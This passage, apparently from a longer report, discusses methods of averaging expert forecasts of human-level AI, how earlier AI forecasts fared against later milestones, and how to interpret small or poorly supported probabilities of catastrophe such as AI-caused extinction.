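The mean depends mostly on the highest answer. The 50% answer contributes 10 of the mean's 11.2 percentage points, and the mean barely changes if the most skeptical person says one in a million instead of one in ten thousand. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both the highest and lowest answers, while the median depends only on the middle one.

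The case for the mean is strongest when one of the five people is right and there is no way to tell who. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall probability is the mean of their answers. The mean also suits expected-value calculations, because averaging the five people's expected losses gives the same result as using their mean probability. The objection is that one overconfident or confused respondent can almost entirely determine the mean.

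People who expect careless respondents have reason to prefer the median, since a typing error or a thoughtless "50%" barely affects it. But the median discards information about how high the highest answers are. If the top two had been 1.1% and 1.2%, the median would still be 1%, although nobody in the group would be seriously worried.

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds take extreme answers at face value. They argue that moving from 1% to 0.01% takes about as much evidence as moving from 50% to 1%, so an average should give the two moves similar weight. With this method, it also doesn't matter whether people's answers are averaged before or after they respond to new evidence, because doubling every person's odds doubles the result. The order does matter with the arithmetic mean. Suppose two people say 1% and 50%, and a discovery then doubles each person's odds. Their answers become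 about 2% and 66.7%, with a mean of 34.3%. Averaging the original answers first, to get 25.5%, and then doubling the odds gives 40.6%. The drawback of the geometric mean of odds is its sensitivity to extreme answers. In the last row of the table, one person's careless zero outweighs the other four answers.

Adamczewski found that zeros make the method unusable for ESPAI. Many respondents typed 0% or 100%, and for nearly any year, many of the fitted curves have values that a computer can't distinguish from 0 or 1. He tried capping the extreme answers, but then the result depends on the cap. With the five answers above, raising every answer below 0.1% to 0.1% gives about 1.4%, while a floor of 1% gives 3.4% and a floor of 10% gives 14.7%. For ESPAI's dates, he estimates that the capped method roughly matches the ordinary mean when it treats every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above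 90% as 90%. He considers that an extreme degree of distrust in the extreme answers, given that half of the respondents had to supply dates for exactly 10% and 90%.

### From individual curves to a headline year

Before averaging, AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each ESPAI respondent's three answers so that it can combine responses from people who were asked about different years or probabilities.

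If F(t) is the curve's probability of arrival within t years, the computer chooses the shape and scale that minimize

Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

where pᵢ is the respondent's probability for year tᵢ. The team then averages the curves vertically. For 2040, say, it takes the probability that each curve gives and computes the mean, and it repeats this for every year.

Adamczewski found that some of the individual fits are very bad. Squared error gives the same penalty to a five-point miss near 50% and a five-point miss near 99%, even though the second is a far larger change in odds. A curve may therefore pass exactly through two points and miss the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. He informally estimated that this method fits more than 15% of the answers extremely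 poorly.

Yet the combined forecast barely moved when Adamczewski fitted the curves in other ways. He tried a measure of error that penalizes such misses, then other standard families of curve, and then flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, with almost the same result each time. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, but he writes that he does not fully understand why it happened.

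Replacing the mean with the median made a large difference. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so it concentrates the probability in a shorter period. For FAOL, this happens because respondents are polarized: one large group puts the chance by 2080 near zero, and another puts it near 100%. The median moves from the low group's answers to the high group's as soon as most respondents give high answers. The mean climbs slowly throughout, and the remaining doubters still hold it down even for dates centuries away.

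Averaging probabilities for each year usually gives a different curve from averaging years for each probability, but taking medians gives the same curve either way. This is because at least half of the respondents give a probability of 50% or more by 2060 exactly when at least half have their own 50% date in 2060 or earlier. Adamczewski chose the median only for this convenience, and rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

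His most debatable change was to combine HLMI and FAOL. He treats them as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight:

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the FAOL analysis gives 2110, while the published paper gives 2116.) The combined forecast reaches 80% slightly earlier than the HLMI forecast alone, even though half of its weight comes from the much later FAOL answers. The only possible cause is the median, which cuts off the long tail.

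Adamczewski argues for combining the questions on practical grounds, since readers remember one date and authors will pick one if a survey offers two. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. So the survey has become publicly known for the earlier date, which fits less well with respondents' forecasts for particular jobs.

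The objection to 2073 is that it may not be a forecast of any well-defined event. If respondents saw a real difference between machines doing every task and machines doing every job, averaging the two answers combines forecasts of different events, and the equal weights are arbitrary. Adamczewski replies that the published figures already combine fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ greatly. Anyone who objects to combining different wordings should therefore also object to 2047 and report four separate forecasts.

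Of his changes, he is most confident about showing how much the respondents disagree, which does not affect the date. In his combined analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He recommends that a one-sentence summary quote two points on the curve, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of the midpoint.

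## How earlier forecasts turned out

Changing the wording of a question or the method of averaging can move a survey's headline date for HLMI by decades. Nobody can yet score these forecasts for accuracy, because no machine meets the definition of HLMI. But some older predictions have come due, as have many forecasts of nearer events such as benchmark scores, company revenues and mathematical proofs.

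Two of the early polls are old enough for a partial check. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll, 18% of participants expected machine intelligence at adult human level within 20 years, and another 19% chose 50 years. Both groups were too early. The median forecast in Müller and Bostrom's poll is harder to fault. It gave a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2022, so even if that probability was right, they would most likely not have arrived by then.

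### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to judge the whole history of AI predictions. They used a database of 257 statements about AI, going back to 1950, that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint when someone gave a range, and the stated year when someone gave a year for a 50% chance. He also used the date unchanged when someone gave one only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI. He had to guess at some phrases, such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date.

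The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert; 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had no visible benefit. They also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

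The fifteen failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction with an earlier date had failed, and the other eighty were still open. The failures show that some people were far too optimistic, but not how accurate the remaining predictions will be.

The comparison between experts and non-experts had a worse problem. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. One column recorded how each prediction was reached, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries, and exactly 62 predictions had that label. An AI researcher who backed a prediction with a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert, while an outsider who relied on experts' opinions would have counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil,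 Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups.

Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, blamed a misunderstanding between the two of them about how he had coded the data, and noted that Grace could find the error only because they had published the data. Armstrong then compared the predictions again, this time by the predictor's field:

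| Group | Human-level AI 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to name a date 10 to 25 years away. The data therefore no longer support the claim that experts forecast like everyone else, though the data also don't show that experts forecast better.

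People who publish predictions may be more optimistic than their colleagues. AI Impacts (2015) compared a database of published predictions with surveys of similar people and found that the survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later. People with exciting views have more reason to announce them, so a list of famous failed predictions probably exaggerates how wrong the field as a whole has been.

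Armstrong and Sotala also made a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts tend to judge well when they face the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and neither is true of predicting human-level AI. They also distinguished progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress by insight. People can predict grind fairly well. To illustrate insight, they asked how anyone would estimate when mathematicians would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. They took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close.

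### Milestones from the surveys of researchers

ESPAI's forecasts for narrower tasks provide a more recent test. In 2016, respondents expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, was soon writing them for students. The same respondents expected a machine to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022, but in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers still placed that in the future.

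Showing that a milestone came later than forecast is harder than showing that it came early, because the 2023 survey asked what leading labs could build, whether or not they tried. A working system proves that a task is feasible, but a system may not exist only because nobody thought it was worth the money.

The largest known forecasting error is in mathematics. In the 2023 survey reported by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics later than that. In September 2026, less than three years after the survey, AI agents at OpenAI solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Respondents had expected AI to fold laundry well over a decade before it could do mathematics of this kind. They may have assumed that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines, but mathematics has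 often been easier for machines than handling objects.

A 50% date that proves more than twenty years too late is evidence against using these surveys to rank tasks by difficulty. It also weakens one argument for late HLMI dates, that the hardest intellectual work would delay HLMI. It does not show that every respondent was wrong, since some had given a substantial chance that the task would be done in the early years.

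### Thirty-eight tournament questions

XPT participants gave probabilities in 2022 for events that other people could later check. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament summary reports how much probability each group had given to what then happened in AI:

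| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad in July 2025. For a single event that happened, the Brier penalty is the squared distance between the stated probability and 1:

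- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95
- domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

The worst possible penalty is 1. Both groups did badly on this question, but one surprise doesn't prove poor calibration. A 2.3% chance is about 1 in 43, and someone who correctly gave that chance to 43 unrelated events would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one of them happen (1 − 0.977⁴³). The Olympiad question is also famous partly because the result was a surprise, while unlikely events that don't happen get little attention.

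The forecasts for all four AI results erred in the same direction, which is more telling than a single miss. The same improvements in language models raised all four results, so the outcomes were not independent. If they had been, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If the least likely outcome had guaranteed the other three, the chance would have been 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The chance implied by each group's forecasts is somewhere between these two extremes. This is good evidence that the superforecasters underrated AI progress, and weaker evidence that the experts did.

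Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

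Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

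The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Still, the result casts doubt on trusting a forecaster's judgment over an extrapolated trend, at least over two or three years.

### A group that expected rapid progress

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. AI Digest asked people for forecasts of 2025. According to Epoch AI, half of the 421 respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that it would have extremely bad consequences above 10%. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's posts and newsletter, so they don't represent AI researchers in general.

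| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
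| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and reasonably close on two more, but they clearly underestimated the computer security scores. Some had expected companies to hold back high scores in this area for fear of extra scrutiny. FrontierMath was easier to forecast than its full-year rise from 2% suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score to 24% while the survey was open.

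The largest forecasting error was on revenue. Part of the error came from the starting value, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The three companies' combined rate was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. But even from that starting point, the median forecast of 3.4-fold growth would have given only about $22 billion, and actual growth was about 4.8-fold. People who expected machines to outperform all human workers within a few years still underestimated revenue.

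The forecasters also overestimated how much the public would worry. Epoch AI suggests that benchmarks are easier to forecast because they have better data to extrapolate from, and that many people probably entered a round 1% or 2% for public concern without much thought.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for computer security, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. The average Brier penalty for these forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's accuracy.

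### The expert panel's first results

LEAP's near-term forecasts of AI ability have tended to be too low. Late in 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

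That five-year error is less dramatic than it sounds. A commenter on the institute's article pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. The new model solved only two more than the earlier models combined.

The panel also forecast the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete at a set success rate. In April and May 2026, the panelists estimated the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an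 Anthropic model, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported. With more than seven months of the year left, that result already exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

#### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That year LEAP panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially assist in solving it. Murphy and colleagues report that the median forecast was about 20% by 2030 among both experts and superforecasters, and 60% by 2040 among experts.

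AI solved two within the next year or so. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents showed that they can by finding, after 88 hours, a case in which part of the fluid speeds up without limit. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* stresses that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years.

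The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In an announcement quoted by Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is valid and proves the right statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check on university computers and found no errors.

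The 60% forecast for 2040 was not bad, since something with a 60% chance should happen more often than not. The 20% forecast for 2030 looks much too low, but it may still score well because of how the question defines "solved". In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Institute has to recognize the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The one earlier prize took seven years from publication to recognition. A similar delay would run past 2030, and the question would resolve as "no". The Brier penalty for the panel's answer of 20.4% would then be 0.04, compared with 0.63 if the Clay Institute recognizes the solution in time.

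Mayland gave 2% for 2027, almost entirely because of the two-year rule, and 40% for 2030. The biggest influence on his forecasts was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. The date proved nearly right, although a rival company solved one first.

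Even people close to the work had little warning of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described an attempt on the hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude. The attempt failed but improved a known result on a related question. The proof came three months later. This fits Armstrong and Sotala's view that insight is hard to predict, though their hint about the problem's age was of no use.

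### From short questions to long ones

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the probability of various catastrophes by 2100, including human extinction. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not share a distinctive view of the risk, so their record is not a reason to favor any particular long-term forecast.

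Among AI Digest's respondents, those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later made about equally accurate forecasts for 2025. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

These findings don't prove that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. In XPT, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so the results can't show much about who forecasts best. Many of the questions also rewarded people for expecting little change, a habit that would fail in the cases that matter most for extinction.

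Even a perfect record of short-term forecasts might not settle the long-term dispute, because two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates for human-level AI are far apart largely because they disagree about how much benchmark progress brings it closer.

The same goes for risk. Suppose a skeptic gives rapid AI progress a 10% chance, and puts the risk of extinction at 1% if progress is rapid and 0.1% if it isn't. Her overall estimate is

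0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.19%

After several surprises like the Olympiad, she raises the chance of rapid progress to 50%. Her estimate becomes

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.55%

Her estimate has nearly tripled but is still far below the 3% that XPT's AI experts gave. She disagrees with them mostly about how dangerous rapid progress would be, which no benchmark tests directly.

More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which domain experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The institute plans to use the results to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years view long-term risk differently from those who forecast badly.

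## How to read a small or poorly supported probability

Past forecasts can't show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A reader can still ask how people arrived at each number. Two people may both say "one in a million" when one has counted cases and the other only wants to avoid saying "impossible".

### What a small number can report

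Some small probabilities are measured rates, like a radium atom's chance of decaying within a year. Others come from a model, like the chance that an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity will hit Earth. Nobody has seen such an impact, but as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

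The extinction estimates from surveys and tournaments are at best considered judgments. A forecaster weighs arguments, comparisons and hunches, then states a probability. That probability can reflect everything the forecaster knows, including doubts about any model, but nobody else can reconstruct how the forecaster reached it.

A respondent may also give a small probability just to avoid saying zero. Someone who finds extinction by AI absurd, but has learned never to call anything impossible, might enter 1% with little thought. On a questionnaire, that answer looks the same as a 1% reached after a month of thought.

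### Zero and "cannot be ruled out"

The respondent has a good reason to avoid zero. Evidence changes a belief by multiplying its odds:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the belief is true

Someone who gives a belief a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and then sees evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the belief is true than if it is false, should move to about 1 in 1,000. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength should bring them to about even odds. Someone who starts at zero stays there, because zero times anything is zero. Seven XPT participants gave a probability of zero for extinction from AI. Taken literally, this means that nothing they could observe would raise their estimate.

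Cromwell's rule, the ban on probabilities of zero, was named by the statistician Dennis Lindley after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would give even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of about one in a million, so that astronauts returning with cheese could change his mind. He made an exception for statements that are true or false by logic alone.

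The rule excludes zero but gives no reason to prefer any other number. A scientist who says that a disaster "cannot be ruled out" could mean a chance of 1 in 50 or 1 in 10⁴⁰, so a journalist who reports the phrase as 1% has made up the number.

### When nothing has happened yet

Counting can help even with an event that has never happened. Suppose that n independent trials, each with the same chance p of the event, have all passed without it. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is still compatible with the record by the usual 95% standard:

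(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well when n is above 30. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the upper bound on the drug's stroke rate is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500.

The true rate could be anywhere below that, including zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, says that regulators tell companies to use the rule for some side effects that turn up only after a drug goes on sale. The guide warns that this can make these side effects look more common than they are. The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event if it had happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many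 patients they followed, and for how long.

For large disasters, the rule usually gives a weak bound. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for more than 80 years. If each year counts as an independent trial, which is doubtful, the upper bound is just under 4% a year. At that rate, the chance that somebody uses one within the next 50 years could still be as high as about 85%. For machines that outperform people at every task, n is zero, so the rule gives no bound.

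### When the argument itself may be wrong

Models can produce much smaller numbers than counting can. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a reader should not simply adopt such a number as a credence. The number holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

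Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. The report looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation by far would be a mistake in the report.

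A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers, which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

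Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

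This correction matters only for extreme figures. If the report had put the risk at 5%, the same doubts would have changed it to 4.995%. Doubt about an argument also lowers an estimate of 99.9999% for the same reason that it raises one of 0.0001%.

The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that people have "very little idea" what value to give it, yet the total depends on it heavily. With the report's one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the results are:

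| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger, so the sensible figure for the left-hand column is roughly the probability a person would have given the catastrophe if nobody had made the argument. That probability may be fairly high if someone has described a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen. Ord and colleagues contrast this with dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but there is no known way that it could, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to do so.

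They also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

#### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) as their test case. In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was about to switch it on. Critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. CERN commissioned a safety review. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) concluded that microscopic black holes present "no conceivable danger".

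Much of their case rests on similar collisions that have already occurred in nature. Since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have struck it with at least the energy of an LHC collision. Ellis and colleagues equate this to about 100,000 complete LHC programs, and they estimate the equivalent of about 10³¹ programs for the visible universe. Applied mechanically, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe per program of 3 in 100,000 from the Earth's survival, and 3 in 10³¹ from the survival of stars across the universe.

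But cosmic rays produce fast-moving particles that might fly straight through the Earth, while some of the collider's products could be slow enough to stay. The record of survival is also biased, because if collisions often destroyed planets, the only people left to examine the evidence would live on planets that had survived.

The reviewers therefore relied on several layers of argument about black holes. According to accepted physics, microscopic black holes evaporate almost at once. If they did not, most would carry an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have built up inside the Earth and Sun long ago, yet we see no effect on either. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take billions of years to do harm or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

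There is danger only if all of these arguments fail. If each of three arguments had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, all three would fail only once in a million cases. A mistake common to all three would make them more likely to fail together.

Ord and colleagues admired the layers but did not think the review should settle the question. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the probability that the safety case is flawed and disaster follows must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15%. They saw no argument for a figure that low, though they stressed that the numbers were illustrative.

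Experts missed such a flaw in the safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State. An influential analysis put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year of operation. It had around 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety case ignored the bias in the record of survival. Their corrected bound was less than one in a trillion a year, so correcting the flaw revealed no extra danger.

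*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), on the Brookhaven collider, warned that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "far from negligible" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argued that the published bounds were not small anyway, given what was at stake. A probability of two in a billion a year, multiplied by 6.5 billion people, comes to 13 expected deaths a year. Kent also objected that physicists and administrators had chosen the standard of acceptable risk without involving the public or professional risk managers.

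Physicists have not published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the safety reviewers, spoke at Oxford of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure can only be the probability if the physics is right, because nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. The LHC has since run for years without harming the Earth, but that would very probably have happened even if the risk had been one in a million.

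### Risk, uncertainty and ranges

Economists have long distinguished chances that people can measure from those they can't. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, called the first "risk" and the second "uncertainty". A fire insurer faces risk because it knows roughly how many houses will burn, though not which ones. Someone starting an unusual business faces uncertainty because there is no group of similar cases to count. By this definition, the chance of extinction from AI is an uncertainty.

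Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty doesn't rule out putting a number on the latter. Knight wrote that when only a single case is at issue, there is "no difference for conduct" between them, because a person turns an opinion into a fraction and treats it like any other probability. He added that hardly any decision is completely isolated, except one that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. A gamble with everyone's life would presumably be isolated too.

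Many people do act as though the difference matters. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. A player draws one marble and can choose between bets with the same prize:

| Bet | Wins on | Winning marbles |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30 |
| II | blue | 0 to 60 |
| III | red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
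| IV | blue or yellow | 60 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. Preferring I to II makes sense if red is more likely than blue. But yellow wins under both III and IV, so preferring IV to III makes sense only if blue is more likely than red. No set of probabilities for the three colors fits both preferences.

Either these people are making a mistake, or a single probability leaves out something they reasonably care about. *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) identifies the missing element as the weight of evidence, meaning how much a person knows, regardless of which outcome that knowledge favors. In standard theory, only the probability affects the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) attributes another explanation to Al-Najjar and Weinstein. People may suspect that whoever offers a bet on an unknown mix has an advantage over them,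 and this suspicion is a good rule of thumb outside the laboratory. Some experiments also suggest that the Ellsberg pattern is less common than its fame would lead people to expect.

Imprecise probability allows a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If a third of the balls in an urn are red and an unknown share of the rest are blue, drawing red has a probability of exactly 1/3, and drawing blue has a range from 0 to 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a state of mind to a committee whose members each hold an exact probability. When evidence arrives, each member updates separately. Suppose three members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and then see evidence that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their figures become about 0.5%, 4.8% and 36%, while a member who started at zero would stay at zero.

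A range shows how thin the evidence is, which a bare "1%" does not. But somebody still has to choose its ends, and a person who can't tell 1% from 2% may find it just as hard to say why the range should stop at 0.1% instead of 0.01%. A range also makes it harder to choose what to do when different probabilities within it would justify different actions.

### How a wide range raises the average

A forecaster who says "somewhere between 0.1% and 10%" may have no view about which part of the range is more likely, but people often have a rough distribution in mind. Suppose this forecaster spreads her belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step has the same length. She then thinks the true figure is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%.

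The middle of her range is 1%, but the mean is about twice that. For a spread like hers from a to b,

mean = (b − a) / ln(b/a) = (10% − 0.1%) / ln(100) ≈ 2.1%

The lower half of the scale averages 0.39% and the upper half 3.9%, and she gives them equal weight, so her mean is 2.1%. This is also her probability for the event itself. If she drew one coin from a bag in which half the coins land heads 0.39% of the time and half 3.9%, her chance of heads would be the same 2.1%. She should use this number to calculate an expected loss.

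With the middle held at 1%, more uncertainty means a higher mean:

| Range | Middle | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 1% | 1% |
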